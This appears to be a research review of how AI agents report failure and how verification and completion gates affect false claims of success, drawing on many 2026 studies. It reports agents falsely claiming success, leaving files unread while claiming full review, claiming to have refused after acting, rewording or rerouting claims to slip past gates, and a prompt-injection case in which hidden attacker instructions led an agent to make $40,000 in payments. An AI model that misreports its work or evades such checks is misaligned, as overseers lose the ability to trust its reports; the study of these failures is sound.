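A list is a weaker check than a matched record because it does not tie a number to its meaning. If the list contains 95 because a card costs $95 a year, a claim that the card saves the customer $95 passes the number test. VERITYGATE also permits 0, 1, 2 and 3 everywhere. In the mailbox example, it would probably catch a report of five emails but would accept a report of two.

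The check can also be too strict. It compares numbers as text, so it rejected 2400.0 when the list contained 2400.00. In a sample of 25 claims, the gate rejected four that all three human raters accepted, mostly for this reason.

Only 19.7% of GPT-4o-mini's claims and 52.1% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's passed on the first attempt. Most of the rest failed because they cited the wrong type of evidence, such as a record of annual fees for a comparison between cards, so a failure does not mean that the claim was invented. After one retry, all 841 of Sonnet's remaining failures cited the wrong type of evidence, and only one also had an unlisted number.

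The retry raised Sonnet's pass rate slightly, to 54.3%, but reduced the number of passing claims per explanation from 7.15 to 6.67. The revision therefore also lost usable claims, though Gupta interprets the drop as the model abandoning claims it cannot support. One reason for the loss may be that the system keeps whichever version has fewer failures, which can favor a shorter list with fewer good claims.

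### What a valid record cannot show

A signature shows only that the output has not changed since the runtime recorded it, not that the output was right. In the revenue example, the record would contain half the rows, and the agent's total of $32,000 would match them. Maxwell acknowledges that when a faulty tool reports success, the result is a validly signed false record.

A record also doesn't show whether the agent used the right tool or asked the right question. If the agent misspells "Alice" as "Alise" when searching a mailbox, the search returns nothing, and "Alice sent no emails" passes Basu's check because the result count is zero. This error is especially awkward because it reads like an honest report of missing evidence. Basu's record stores only a hash of the search terms, so a reviewer could not find the misspelling from the record alone. Maxwell's system compares the file names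 and addresses in the answer with those in the call, but it would not detect that the agent should have searched a different mailbox.

The agent can also draw the wrong conclusion from a sound result. Hu and colleagues wrote 16 misleading claims that shared enough words with their sources to satisfy a simple support check. All 16 passed, and their receipts were valid. On a separate set of 384 claims and passages, a stricter check that looked for conflicting names, numbers and statements reduced the share of unsupported claims accepted from 32.3% to 7.3%. Such a check requires the same kind of judgment as checking whether an ordinary citation supports a claim.

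Finally, the records cover only calls that pass through the recorder. If the agent deleted a file through a command line outside Maxwell's system, the system would not record the deletion, and a true report of it would look invented.

### Does a mismatch lead to an admission?

A mismatch has different consequences in the four systems, but none of them requires the agent to state what it could not establish.

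| System | Response to a mismatch |
|---|---|
| NabaOS (Basu) | Warns the user, or blocks the response in strict mode |
| Epistemic Guard (Maxwell) | Asks the agent to rewrite; blocks unsigned memory entries |
| *Actions with Receipts* (Hu and colleagues) | Rejects the receipt but leaves the answer unchanged |
| VERITYGATE (Gupta) | Asks for one rewrite, then removes failing claims without telling the user |

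Kaynar and colleagues come closer to measuring admissions, because they counted honest failures with and without a checker they call the Monitor. After a tool returns an error, a stronger model advises the agent as it works. At the end, code checks whether the main values in the answer appear in the tools' outputs and recalculates totals from the returned rows. The stronger model then checks whether the answer addresses the original question. If a check fails, the agent can revise its answer once.

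They also tested a prompt rule that told the agent to report unavailable data and never to invent a value.

| | No remedy | Prompt rule | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45.6% | 44.9% | 56.3% |
| Fabricated | 17.3% | 13.7% | 10.8% |
| Honest failure | 37.1% | 41.4% | 33.0% |

The Monitor reduced fabrication more than the prompt rule did, but honest failures also fell, because agents found more correct answers. Among runs that did not end in a correct answer, the share that failed honestly rose from 68% to about 75% with either remedy. By this measure, the Monitor was no better than a sentence in the prompt at replacing fabrication with honest failure. It was better at helping agents complete the task, and some of that help was advice from the stronger model. "Honest failure" is a generous label, since it includes runs that stated no result or produced no answer.

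Checking answers against the tool outputs worked better than relying on a model's judgment alone. In an early version, the stronger model decided whether an answer was fabricated without this check. It rejected 118 answers, of which 39 were correct and 46 were wrong.

Sethi and colleagues' status line, OK or FAILED, is one way to include an admission of failure in the record. The agent reported honestly more than 99% of the time after writing FAILED, but fabricated in 46% to 49% of cases when it omitted the line. Software could require the line by rejecting any answer without one and accepting a failure report as a valid result. However, Sethi and colleagues tested the line only as an instruction in the prompt, and a gate that accepted OK would still rely on the agent's account of its own work.

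Fabrication remained hardest to prevent when tools returned partial data. The prompt rule did not reduce it in these runs, and the Monitor reduced it only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In 224 of 324 such runs, the Monitor never acted because it was triggered by errors and none appeared. If a tool also returned the total number of rows, the code could compare that total with the number of rows received, and the agent could report how many were missing.

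## If an agent may claim success only after a check has passed, does it admit failure?

A record of tool calls can show that an agent edited a file, but not that the edit fixed the bug. Developers can add a completion gate, which checks the finished work and blocks any report of success until the check passes. Such gates can make false claims of success rare. But in the largest experiment, the system stopped most runs before the agent had done anything, so the results show little about whether an agent that fails will admit it.

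### What agents report when nothing checks them

Without a gate, agents often report success after failing. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 customer-service runs by eight model families on τ²-bench, where a program compares the final state of the system with the correct one. The agents failed in 1,730 runs, which Advani sorted by closing message using lists of telltale phrases. The labels matched a human reader's in 91.5% of a sample of 200.

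| Domain | Failed runs | Claimed success | Admitted failure | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

"Admitted failure" is defined generously, since it includes handing the customer to a human and asking whether to proceed. In telecom, where the simulated customer can check the result independently, agents rarely claimed a false success and usually admitted failure. This suggests that an outside check might encourage honesty, but the domains also have different tasks, and Advani wants more cases like telecom before concluding that the check was the cause.

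In AppWorld, another benchmark, coding agents write "success" or "fail" to a database when they finish. Older models such as GPT-4o recorded success in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs that Advani analyzed. Newer models also overstate their work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents sets of files to review, and in 67.9% of runs the agents left at least one required file entirely unread. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report that either claimed a full review or did not mention the unread files.

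A model judge that only reads the transcript would make a poor completion gate. Advani tried five judges with several prompts on τ²-bench. Given one false success and one true one, the best combination of judge and prompt would pick out the false one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The judges took confident closing language as evidence that the agent had finished, so a useful gate has to test the work itself.

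### A theorem about the word "done"

Goal-Autopilot, released in June 2026, does this with commands that test the agent's output. It works in four steps.

1. A model compiles the user's goal into a plan. Each step of the plan has a command that tests the result, for instance by running a test file.
2. A scheduler starts the agent afresh for each step and gives it the saved plan instead of the whole history.
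3. The agent does the work, and the controller runs the command.
4. The controller marks the task "done" only if the required commands have run and passed. Otherwise the task stays unfinished, which the developers call an "honest stall".

The developers prove a "No-False-Success" theorem, which states that if the system ends in "done", the user's goal has been met. In simplified notation, let $D$ mean that the system reports "done", $E_i$ that check $i$ ran and passed, $C_i$ that the condition behind check $i$ holds, and $G$ that the goal has been met. The theorem needs three assumptions.

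- Soundness: a check passes only if its condition holds, so $E_i \Rightarrow C_i$.
- Enforcement: the system cannot report "done" unless every required check ran and passed, so $D \Rightarrow E_1 \wedge \dots \wedge E_n$.
- Coverage: the conditions together entail the goal, so $C_1 \wedge \dots \wedge C_n \Rightarrow G$.

The proof chains them together:

$$D \;\Rightarrow\; E_1 \wedge \dots \wedge E_n \;\Rightarrow\; C_1 \wedge \dots \wedge C_n \;\Rightarrow\; G.$$

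The argument is short because its assumptions already contain almost all of its conclusion. The developers can test enforcement once for all tasks because it is a property of the controller's code, but coverage has to hold for each new plan, and a language model writes the plans. The developers concede that nobody can generally establish coverage by inspecting the code.

Soundness and coverage also overlap. Suppose a step calls for a function that removes duplicate links, but its command tests only whether the file exists. If $C_i$ means "the function works", the check is unsound. The check is sound if $C_i$ means "the file exists", but then the plan doesn't cover the goal. Either way, the command doesn't test the function, so the system can report a false success.

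The theorem promises nothing about useful work, since a system that never reported "done" would satisfy it.

Bhardwaj and colleagues prove a similar result for their own system, but they state that it guarantees only that a passing verdict exists, not that the work deserved one. They found 47 gates in their catalog that would pass even if the thing they were meant to check was missing. After repairs, the gates accepted none of 209 deliberately damaged outputs, but they accepted 23.3% of outputs damaged in new ways. The first result had mainly shown that the gates could catch the kinds of damage used to improve them.

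A gate can pass work even when some of its checks never ran. *Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes a software release gate that counted violations only among the checks that had produced a result. One database was not ready, so neither of the two checks for false alarms ran, and only six of eight consistency checks did. The gate found no violations among the checks that ran and kept passing builds for about two weeks. Jeon's fix compares the number of checks run with the number expected, and adds a third verdict, "unable to determine", which fails the build.

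### The plan that lost a dot

The coverage problem appeared in an early trial of Goal-Autopilot on seven small programming tasks. One task asked for a program called `hello.py` and a file of tests for it. The weakest model dropped the dot and wrote a plan for `hellopy.py`. Its three checks tested whether that file existed, was executable and ran. The plan left out the test file. The agent created `hellopy.py`, all three checks passed, and the system reported "done".

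Another plan was even further from the user's goal. The user wanted a calculator that evaluated arithmetic expressions and rejected malicious input, but the plan specified a function that added two integers, and the agent wrote that function.

With this model, the system falsely reported success on three of the seven tasks. A plain ReAct agent using the same model made no false claims, though the developers did not count a run in which it produced no code and their software still recorded a success. Seven tasks are too few to compare the two systems. But in the three failures, the agent did what the plan required and the gate certified it, which shows how a completion gate can itself lead to false success.

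Coding agents make the same mistake without a formal plan. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) counted 56 claims that treated a finished step or a narrow check as proof that something larger worked. In one, an agent reported that a program "should start normally" after a test that never exercised the program's actual services. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) found a similar problem when agents had to write their own acceptance tests because they couldn't see the benchmark's. In 35 reports, agents certified work that later failed the benchmark. A few had noticed a discrepancy but blamed it on something other than their work.

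To address the problem, Goal-Autopilot's developers added an audit between planning and work. A short script looks for three kinds of omission:

- a Python file named in the goal but not in the plan
- a request for tests that the plan never mentions
- a requirement to reject bad input that the plan never mentions

If the script finds nothing wrong, a model judge checks the plan against the goal for other missing requirements. The system starts work only if the plan passes both checks.

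The script compares wording, and the published code searches the descriptions of the steps as well as their commands. A plan could therefore pass by mentioning a requirement in a description, even if no command tests it.

In the early trial, the audit turned all three false successes into stalls. It also made the same model stall on two tasks that it had completed correctly without the audit.

### The 3,150-run comparison

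The main experiment had 70 tasks. Twenty were small programming "traps", for which an obvious solution is wrong, and 50 came from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real bug reports from open-source projects. Each of three models attempted every task five times with each of three systems, making 3,150 runs in all. Each run had a ten-minute limit, and work counted as correct if it passed hidden tests.

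The developers compared Goal-Autopilot, with its audit switched on, to two other designs. In Reflexion, the agent critiques its own attempts and tries again. In StateFlow, the agent moves through a plan much as it does in Goal-Autopilot, but it can report success without having run and passed the checks.

| System | True success | False success | Stalled | Correct but not claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
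| Goal-Autopilot | 80 | 10 | 928 | 32 |
| Reflexion | 92 | 85 | 674 | 199 |
| StateFlow | 293 | 263 | 488 | 6 |

The developers' table lists 85 true successes for Goal-Autopilot, which makes that row add up to 1,055 runs instead of 1,050. In the text, they report a success rate of 26.67% on the 300 trap runs and zero on SWE-bench Lite. That gives 80 successes, which would bring the row's total to 1,050.

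False successes were much rarer with Goal-Autopilot, though only on the SWE-bench tasks.

| Share of runs with a false success | Trap tasks | SWE-bench Lite | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-Autopilot | 1.67% | 0.67% | 0.95% |
| Reflexion | 2.67% | 10.27% | 8.10% |
| StateFlow | 3.33% | 33.73% | 25.05% |

On the trap tasks, the gap between Goal-Autopilot and StateFlow could be due to chance. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 4.33 points in Goal-Autopilot's favor to 1 point in StateFlow's. The developers calculated their intervals as if five attempts by one model at one task were independent, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

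When Goal-Autopilot reported "done", it was correct in 80 of 90 cases (89%), compared with 293 of 556 (53%) for StateFlow and 92 of 177 (52%) for Reflexion. But all of Goal-Autopilot's correct reports came from the trap tasks, and all five of its "done" reports on SWE-bench Lite were wrong.

Most of the improvement also comes from one model. The strongest of the three, which the developers describe only as a small frontier model, produced 226 of StateFlow's 263 false successes and all ten of Goal-Autopilot's. The two weaker models rarely claimed a false success under any system. The developers suggest that under Goal-Autopilot these models could not write code plausible enough to pass the checks.

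In the experiment's first run, no model ran for Reflexion or StateFlow because the command that started the agent rejected one of its options. The scripts hid the error and exited normally, and the scoring software counted a normal exit as a claim of success, so both systems appeared to fabricate success every time. The developers noticed because a rate of 100% seemed implausible, and they reran all 2,100 runs of those two systems.

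### Most of the stops came before any work

Goal-Autopilot had a low rate of false success, but it completed very little work and solved none of the SWE-bench tasks. StateFlow must have solved some of them, because at most 290 of its 293 true successes can have come from the trap tasks. Compared with StateFlow, Goal-Autopilot had 253 fewer false successes and 213 fewer true ones, which is a net benefit only if the harm of a false success is more than about 0.84 times the value of a true one.

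The developers examined why the 928 stalled runs had stopped. In 866 of them (93%), the audit had rejected the plan before the agent took any action. Another 43 ran out of time. The remaining 19 included agent errors, unreadable records and three runs that the system had marked "done" although they failed the hidden tests. Those three look like false successes. Counting them would raise the overall rate from 0.95% to 1.24%, still far below the other systems' rates.

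An audit rejection partly meets the definition of abstention, because the system declines to claim success and gives a reason, such as a file missing from the plan. But that reason concerns the plan, and the agent has not tried the task, so nobody can tell from those 866 runs whether it would have reported a failure honestly.

The rejections also don't show that the tasks were impossible, since SWE-bench Lite consists of bugs that programmers have already fixed. The script's rule about file names may have caused many of the rejections, because bug reports often mention files that a fix doesn't need to change. The developers acknowledge that the audit can be too strict. In a pilot of 35 runs, it blocked 14. Seven of these involved the weakest model, where the developers considered the audit protective, and the other seven involved stronger models whose plans they had expected to pass.

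In *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), another gate stopped many runs for reasons other than a false claim. The gate required agents to include progress markers in their messages. It ended 22.7% of runs because a marker was missing, mostly before the agent had finished, and only 1.6% because the agent claimed completion too early.

### How much of the effect belongs to the gate?

Comparing Goal-Autopilot with StateFlow does not isolate the contribution of the completion gate, although the developers argue that it does because the two systems share the same kind of plan, control loop and time limit. Goal-Autopilot also had the audit, which StateFlow lacked, and the audit can prevent a false success by stopping a run before it starts.

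If the audit stopped 866 of the 1,050 runs in the published counts, the agent could work in only 184. Ten of those 184 runs ended in a false success, a rate of 5.4%.

The difference is larger on SWE-bench Lite. Goal-Autopilot stalled in 745 of its 750 runs there and in 183 of the 300 trap runs. Even if the audit caused every stall on the trap tasks, it must also have caused at least 683 on SWE-bench Lite. So the agent started work in at most 67 SWE-bench runs, five of which ended in a false success. The false-success rate among runs where the agent started work is therefore at least 7.5%, compared with the reported 0.67% across all 750 runs.

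These rates aren't directly comparable with StateFlow's 33.73%, because the audit may have let through the easier tasks or the better plans. The completion gate may still have prevented many false successes. The systems showed no clear difference on the trap tasks, where the agent started work in at least 117 of the 300 runs. Separating the audit's effect from the gate's would require running at least two more conditions on the same 70 tasks, Goal-Autopilot without its audit and StateFlow with it.

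The gate also blocked some correct work. In 32 runs the hidden tests passed but the system had not reported "done". In the 35-run pilot, this happened eight times because time ran out before the last check. The system failed to recognize success in those runs, so they shouldn't be counted as honest admissions of failure.

### The VReAct pilot

Afoud and Wu tested VReAct in September 2026 on a much smaller scale, but their agents did start work. Each of their five questions required combining four facts from a set of 20 paragraphs. For one, the agent had to name the son of the Italian navigator who explored a continent's east coast for England, and could identify the continent only from the birthplace of a man named Ignacio Esparza. The agent ran on a small model with 8 billion parameters.

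The rule-based checks included whether an answer existed, whether it was the right type (such as a person for a "who" question) and whether it merely repeated a tool error. If an answer failed, the agent could try again. Once it ran out of attempts, the system abstained.

| Setup | Runs | Correct | No answer | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ReAct | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| ReAct with a planner | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
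| Rule-based checks | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Rule-based checks and a planner | 10 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Rule-based checks, a planner and model judges | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

With rule-based checks and no planner, the system answered four of five questions correctly and declined the other. Each question was asked twice with identical results, for ten runs in total. The agents without checks answered none of the questions, and half of their runs reached a limit of 12 steps. When the researchers removed the limit, the agents repeated the same tool call until the company hosting the model cut them off.

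None of the five setups produced a silent error, so the pilot had no fabricated answers with which to test whether a gate turns fabrication into abstention. Where the system declined to give a final answer, a check had found that there was none to deliver. The checked system ended a search that would otherwise have continued indefinitely and gave the cause. This is useful to an operator, but the controller, not the agent, stopped the search and reported why.

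Even this improvement may not be due to the checks, because the checked setups also had guards. The guard against repeated tool calls might by itself have stopped the loops that the plain agents got stuck in. Afoud and Wu plan to test the checks and the guards separately.

The checks caught bad answers during the runs, issuing 24 rejections. In eight cases the agent then produced a different answer that passed. But an answer could pass even when the agent had not found all the evidence. With rule-based checks alone, it answered four of the five questions correctly but retrieved every required paragraph for only one. Some right answers may have depended on guesswork or the model's memory, and a strict support check might have blocked them.

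Adding a planner created the same coverage problem as in Goal-Autopilot. On the question about the navigator, the agent correctly found that Esparza was born in Guadalajara, Mexico. The next step was meant to identify the navigator but named the wrong person, and the step after that returned Captain James Cook. Each intermediate result passed its check because it existed, had the right type and appeared in a retrieved paragraph. No check compared the steps. The run ended without an answer only because the last step failed. If that step had returned a name, the system might have given a wrong answer even though every check had passed.

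Goal-Autopilot ended the run when its audit rejected a plan, whereas VReAct dropped the plan and gave the agent the question as a single task. VReAct's plan judge rejected all five plans it reviewed, repeatedly on the grounds that they did not guarantee that two things were the same, although no plan can guarantee what a search will return. The agent still answered four of the five questions correctly. A strict audit therefore need not greatly reduce the number of tasks completed if the system has another way to attempt them.

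Afoud and Wu tried two larger models informally. Without checks, these models answered instead of looping, but they sometimes gave fluent wrong answers to harder questions. The rule-based checks passed some of these wrong answers, which a model judge rejected because the evidence did not support them. These are the cases where a gate might turn fabrication into abstention, but the pilot did not measure them systematically.

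### Refusing to start, repairing the work and admitting failure

A system can avoid falsely claiming success in several ways, and only some involve the agent admitting failure. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) separates whether a task is feasible from whether the agent succeeds at it. If something essential is missing from the outset, the agent should decline and identify what is missing. If an obstacle appears only during the work, the agent should stop when it finds it. An agent can also rightly attempt a feasible task and fail. It then has to recognize and report the failure, which no advance check of the task or plan can do.

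A system can be good at refusing impossible tasks while its agent almost never admits failure. *CURA* (2026) studied agents that operate a computer and gave them a gate that judged whether a task was possible before they began. The gate refused 20 of 27 impossible tasks and no possible ones. It missed the other seven, and the agent claimed success on all of them. The agent did not report failure in any of the study's 71 failures. Of these, 64 ended with a claim of completion, six ran out of steps, and a content filter stopped one.

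Rejecting an agent's claim that it has finished can lead it to repair its work. *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) describes a system for small models that checks the working files when the agent tries to finish. If the check fails, the system rejects the attempt and returns instructions for what to do next. It rejected at least one attempt in 40 of 72 runs. Of those 40 runs, 20 ended with all the required files complete, and 36 earned at least half credit.

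In a separate test on 18 tasks, they also switched off five of the six completion checks, and the average score fell from 0.861 to 0.710. The system still showed the agent the task description again before it finished, so this reminder did not replace the checks. In another test, they added an instruction to verify every required file to the prompts of Mingbird and three other systems. The instruction did not detectably narrow Mingbird's lead, but the systems differ in too many ways for this test to isolate the effect of the gate.

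This is better than refusing to start, because the user often gets the finished work. But the scores measure the files, so they can't show whether an agent admitted failure when it still fell short.

Telling an agent that an action failed is often not enough to make it admit failure. When *RUIBench* (2026), a test of agents that control robots through software, reported failed actions back to the agent, the share of failed runs that ended in a claim of completion fell only from 87.5% to 81.2%. Automatic retries reduced it to 75.0% without raising the success rate. The agents often had enough evidence to recognize that they had failed. A fresh model judge, shown only the final images the agent had already received, recognized 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of those from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

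A completion gate can block a false claim of success without changing what the agent writes. In *TraceGrant* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the model still falsely claimed completion in 9.78% of runs with the full system. In a separate stress test, the final gate accepted none of the false claims.

Agents sometimes admit failure after doing substantial work. *AgentSWE* (2026) had coding agents build other agents, then ran those on new tasks. Some runs failed the benchmark's validity gate after substantial work, most often because the new agent's own check had rejected its output and the agent reported the failure. These agents had a check that could fail and a way to report the result. But the benchmark did not test the same agents without the check, so it cannot show that the check led them to admit failure.

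A direct test would save each agent's closing message before the gate acts and, if the gate rejects it, the message the agent writes next. Researchers could apply Advani's three labels to both messages. Among runs that still fail, the rate of admitted failure would rise if the gate makes agents more honest and stay the same if it only blocks false claims of success.

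## What new failures appear once an agent has to pass a gate?

When a gate blocks a claim or action, the agent has to do something else. Sometimes it fixes the problem, as it did in half of the Mingbird runs where the completion check rejected its work. In other experiments, agents mostly repeated themselves, gave up, or reached an answer by a route the gate did not cover.

Suppose a gate rejects a sales figure because the cited report doesn't contain it. The agent can respond in five ways:

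- Repair: it finds a report that contains the figure, or corrects the figure.
- Decline: it drops the claim and tells the user that it found no support.
- Repeat: it submits the same claim again.
- Reword: it writes that sales "rose sharply", which leaves no figure to check.
- Reroute: it puts the figure in a chart label that the gate doesn't read.

Developers want agents to repair the claim or decline honestly.

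### Repairs and repeated attempts

In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) counted what happened after a gate refused a tool call. Their gate checks each proposed call against rules written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, handled customer-service tasks from τ²-bench. In one condition, the agent learned only that the call had not run. In the other, it also learned which rule the call had broken and received a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm.

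| | Refusal only | Refusal with reason |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | 983 | 719 |
| Distinct actions refused | 620 | 526 |
| Attempts per refused action | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Actions later carried out properly | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |
| Tasks completed | 68.9% | 70.9% |

When the gate gave a reason for refusing an action, the agent repeated the action less often and repaired it more often, but repairs remained rare. Some of the refused actions were forbidden outright, so a repair rate near 100% is unrealistic. The count also does not show what the agent did in the other 90% or so of cases. It may have explained the problem to the customer, quietly dropped the request or found a substitute.

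Without the gate, the agents completed 72.7% of tasks. Completion fell to 68.9% when refusals came without reasons, a statistically significant drop, and to 70.9% when they came with reasons, which was not a statistically significant drop.

Even a clear reason does not always end the repetition. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) used τ²-bench's airline tasks, where the booking software carries out any well-formed request, even if the airline's policy forbids it. They added four rule-based checks that read the database before each change and return a reason when they refuse.

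In one task, the customer gives a false time to obtain a cancellation that the policy forbids. The system handled this correctly in 16 of 16 runs with the checks and in at most 1 of 16 without them. The check relied on the booking record rather than the customer's claim. Under τ²-bench's scoring, a blocked agent can succeed on this task just by leaving the booking unchanged.

Another task needed the agent to find a different plan. The agent kept running into the same refusal and failed all five runs.

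Across all 50 tasks, the checks raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with new random seeds produced almost the same gain. On the 26 tasks where a check refused something at least once, success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. Two-thirds of the runs on those tasks still failed, even though the checks had prevented the forbidden changes they were written to detect.

### When the gate is wrong

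An agent can also get stuck because the gate blocks correct work. Reddy and colleagues compared each blocked call with the benchmark's correct solution. Their cancellation check was right all 161 times it blocked a call. Their baggage check was right in only 2 of 42 cases, and the success rate rose slightly when they removed that check. An agent blocked by a faulty check can abandon the correct action or take a wrong one that passes.

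Automatically written rules can be worse. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a language model turn written company policies into rules for a gate. The retail policy requires agents to authenticate the customer first. The model's rule blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication, so no agent could get past the gate, however honest or capable it was.

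Yu and colleagues run simple checks on the rules before using them, such as whether a rule blocks the only tool that could satisfy it. When they switched these checks off, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not work.

They also compared their rule-based gate with a model judge that read the conversation before every change to the database. The agent made five attempts at each of 50 airline tasks.

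| | Average success | Tasks solved all five times | Judge calls | Mean time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 39.2% | 20.0% | 0 | 20.1 s |
| Rule-based gate | 47.6% | 32.0% | 0 | 21.3 s |
| Model judge | 47.2% | 38.0% | 347 | 37.1 s |

The differences in success between the rule-based gate and the judge could be due to chance, but the judge was clearly slower. It made runs 74% longer and needed a model call for every proposed change. Its results also depended on the quality of the model. When Yu and colleagues used a locally run model as the judge, the share of tasks solved all five times fell to 16.0%, half the gate's figure.

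Strong judges also make factual mistakes. To audit the separate rules they used for scoring, Yu and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a second opinion on 160 calls. Claude disagreed with the rules on 77, and in 30 of those the transcript showed that Claude was wrong. For example, it objected to some changes because passengers might already have flown part of the trip, although every flight was still in the future.

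Rules have a different weakness because they enforce only what someone has encoded. On retail tasks, 40 of the calls the gate admitted still broke the policy, and 21 of these fell under two clauses that the compiled rules did not include. A judge given the whole policy could at least have checked the calls against those clauses.

### Satisfying the rule without fixing the problem

The lawyer in *Leiske* removed the quotation marks but kept the false statement, which is the clearest case of rewording in the evidence so far. None of the agent experiments here counted how often a model does the same after a gate rejects its output, so the rate is unknown.

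Yu and colleagues observed agents taking harmful actions that satisfied a gate's rule. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides an attacker's instructions in material the agent reads. Their banking gate allowed payments only to people the user had named or paid before, and refused every attempted payment to the attacker's account.

In 8 of 288 attacked runs, however, the attacker's instructions prompted the agent to pay someone the user had paid before. A second model did this in 11 of 140 runs. In one task where the user had only asked a question, the second model sent $40,000 in four payments. An agent could make such payments because the rule checked who received the money, not whether the user had requested the payment. The results do not establish that a refusal prompted these choices.

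Software that suggests repairs must guard against the same problem. Sankar and colleagues wrote a program that takes a refused call, looks for a similar one that the rules permit, and proves that they permit it. It found one for 88 of 252 refusals caused by a wrong value, most often by changing a refund to go to the original payment method. They ran it on recorded refusals, so no agent received the suggestions. The proof guarantees only that the new call meets the stated conditions. If the condition for preserving the customer's intent is too loose, the program becomes an efficient way to find calls that pass the gate, whether or not they do what the customer wanted.

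### Answering by another route

A search tool can also refuse, reporting that it found nothing reliable instead of returning its closest matches. *Search Engines Never Say No* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) tested this on 557 questions after removing the passages that answered them from a collection of 21 million. It compared ordinary search, a prompt rule telling the model to answer "unknown" when it had no evidence, and a search tool that refused on all 557 questions.

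| Models | Abstained, ordinary search | Abstained, prompt rule | Abstained, tool refused | Wrong, tool refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.4% | 32.3% | 83.7% | 10.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.4% | 17.3% | 3.2% | 43.4% |
| Search-R1 | 0% | – | under 1% | 93.8% |

For the first group, the refusal turned most wrong answers into abstentions, as developers hope a gate will. Abstention rose to 92.5% when the refusal also suggested trying another query or answering "unknown", but was only 29.2% when the tool returned its usual passages with a low-confidence warning.

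Sonnet and Opus answered from memory instead. They were right on 39% of the questions, almost as often as they were wrong. An answer from memory can be useful if the user knows where it came from, but the scoring did not record whether the models disclosed this. The tool could withhold passages but could not control the final answer, so checking that answer would have required a second gate.

Search-R1, a smaller model trained to use search, responded by searching more. Its average rose from 2.9 to 4.6 searches on one set of questions and from 3.5 to 5.2 on the other. In 72% of the wrong answers it gave after refusals, its reasoning included a fabricated finding.

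These refusals were also unrealistically accurate, because the researchers knew which questions had no answer in the collection. With Qwen3-8B searching, a practical detector based on search scores refused only 16% of the unanswerable questions in one set and 37% in the other.

Rerouting also happens outside benchmarks. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of incident, and in two of them Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

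Even an agent's refusal can be false. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark for when agents should not act, describes agents that carry out an irreversible action and then claim to have refused. A check that read only the final message would count this as good behavior. The benchmark catches it by comparing the message with the record of tool calls.

### How "unverified" disappears between agents

An honest admission also has to be kept when other agents pass it on. In many systems one agent proposes an action, a second summarizes the discussion, a third shortens the summary for storage, and a model judge decides whether to approve. In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) tested what happens when the original note says that an action is authorized but that nobody has verified this.

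Summarizers dropped the warning in 10% to 13% of outputs. Models that compressed notes for memory lost it in 36% to 90%, depending on the model. Hu then ran a complete chain with three different judges. The judges approved at most 5% of risky actions when the warning was intact, but 57% to 81% after the summary and compression.

Even with the warning intact, the judges did not carefully distinguish safe requests from unsafe ones. The warning had made them more cautious about everything, so they also rejected 47% to 100% of the safe requests. After the chain, they rejected none of the safe requests.

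Even with a better summarizer that preserved some form of the warning in 98% of cases, two judges still approved 43% and 48% of the risky actions. The summary often stated the authorization first and mentioned the missing verification later, without making clear that the two were connected. Telling the judges to reject unverified authorization worked for some models, but it made one more easily misled when the warning was missing and led another to reject many legitimate requests.

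Hu recommends storing the verification status in a separate field attached to the claim, which each program passes along unchanged, but did not build such a system. The finding matters for any gate that lets a doubtful claim through with a warning, because the next agent may receive the claim without the warning.

### Does training against a checker teach honesty?

Developers can also use a checker during reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Whether this teaches the model to abstain depends on what the score rewards and how often the checker is wrong.

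*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) proposes a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and an intermediate value $r$ for abstaining. A model then gains by answering only when its probability $p$ of being right is greater than $r$. Setting $r$ to 0.9 gives the same threshold as a penalty of $\lambda = 9$ in Kalai and colleagues' scheme.

That calculation assumes that the score is always right. Suppose instead that a checker decides which answers are correct, and that it accepts every right answer and a share $s$ of the wrong ones. Answering now pays when

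$$p + (1-p)s > r, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{r-s}{1-s}.$$

With an abstention reward of $r = 0.5$ and a perfect checker, the model should answer when it is more than 50% confident. If the checker accepts 19% of wrong answers, the threshold falls to 38%. If it accepts more than half, the model should never abstain, however low its confidence. Developers can offset a weak checker by raising the reward for abstaining, but only if they know how often the checker accepts wrong answers.

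Search-R1's training rewarded answers that exactly matched the key and gave nothing for "unknown", which corresponds to $r = 0$. It almost never abstained, which fits the calculation. But Search-R1 also differs from the other models in size, prompt and underlying model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward.

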